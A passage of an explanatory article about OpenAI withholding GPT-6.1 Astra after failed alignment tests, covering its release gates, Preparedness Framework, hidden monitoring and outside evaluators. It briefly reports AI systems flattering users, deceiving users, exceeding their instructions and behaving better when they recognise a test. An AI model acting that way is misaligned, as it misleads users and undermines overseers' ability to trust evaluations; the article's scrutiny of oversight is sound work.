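Unlike in 2025, when good results elsewhere outweighed the testers' doubts, the failed tests were decisive this time, as they should be in a blocking check. But the two decisions also differ because an agent that exceeds its instructions can do more direct damage than a flattering chatbot, and OpenAI now had test results rather than only a feeling. The decision shows that OpenAI will act on a failed test, but we still don't know whether it would stop a popular update because a few testers felt uneasy.

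### What blocks a release now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI confines the model to sandboxes (closed computing environments). Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

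OpenAI now runs alignment tests early. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model before 6.1, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model that fails should not reach OpenAI's own staff. Testing at this stage is sensible because employees' agents can also cause harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separately covers dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A model that reaches "High" capability can't be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. At "Critical" capability, the company also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

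Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company's new monitoring, which users never see, added about 20% to its computing costs for the work it covers.

Legal requirements only partly overlap with this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is closest to the GPT-4o case, but a chatbot that praises weak business plans would probably not qualify as that. For such a fault, users still depend mainly on the promise OpenAI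 made in May 2025.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how strict the standard was that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so one that deceived users as often as the predecessor might have passed. The public is also far more likely to hear about a withheld model than about one that narrowly passed or one that leadership approved against the advisory group's recommendation. One refusal shows that the check can stop a release, but not how often it detects problems.

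OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the limits of each. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user, and an outsider who sees only a good score can't tell whether this happened.

OpenAI has another method, deployment simulation, for predicting how a model will behave in use. It works best with representative data from real use, which outside evaluators often can't get, according to a company post carried in PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI model behavior*. There are good reasons not to share private conversations, but as a result the people best placed to predict another problem like GPT-4o's work for the company that wants to release the model.

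*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The argument is strong, because the company bears the cost of a delay while other people bear much of the risk. But moving the decision to a regulator would not be enough. A regulator that received only OpenAI's own test results would be like the Australian department that accepted Deloitte's assurance about its references.

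OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, says that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They depend on OpenAI for access, but they can examine far more than a press statement contains. The most useful things they could publish for each release would be the pass mark set before testing, the score, and whether anyone overruled the result.
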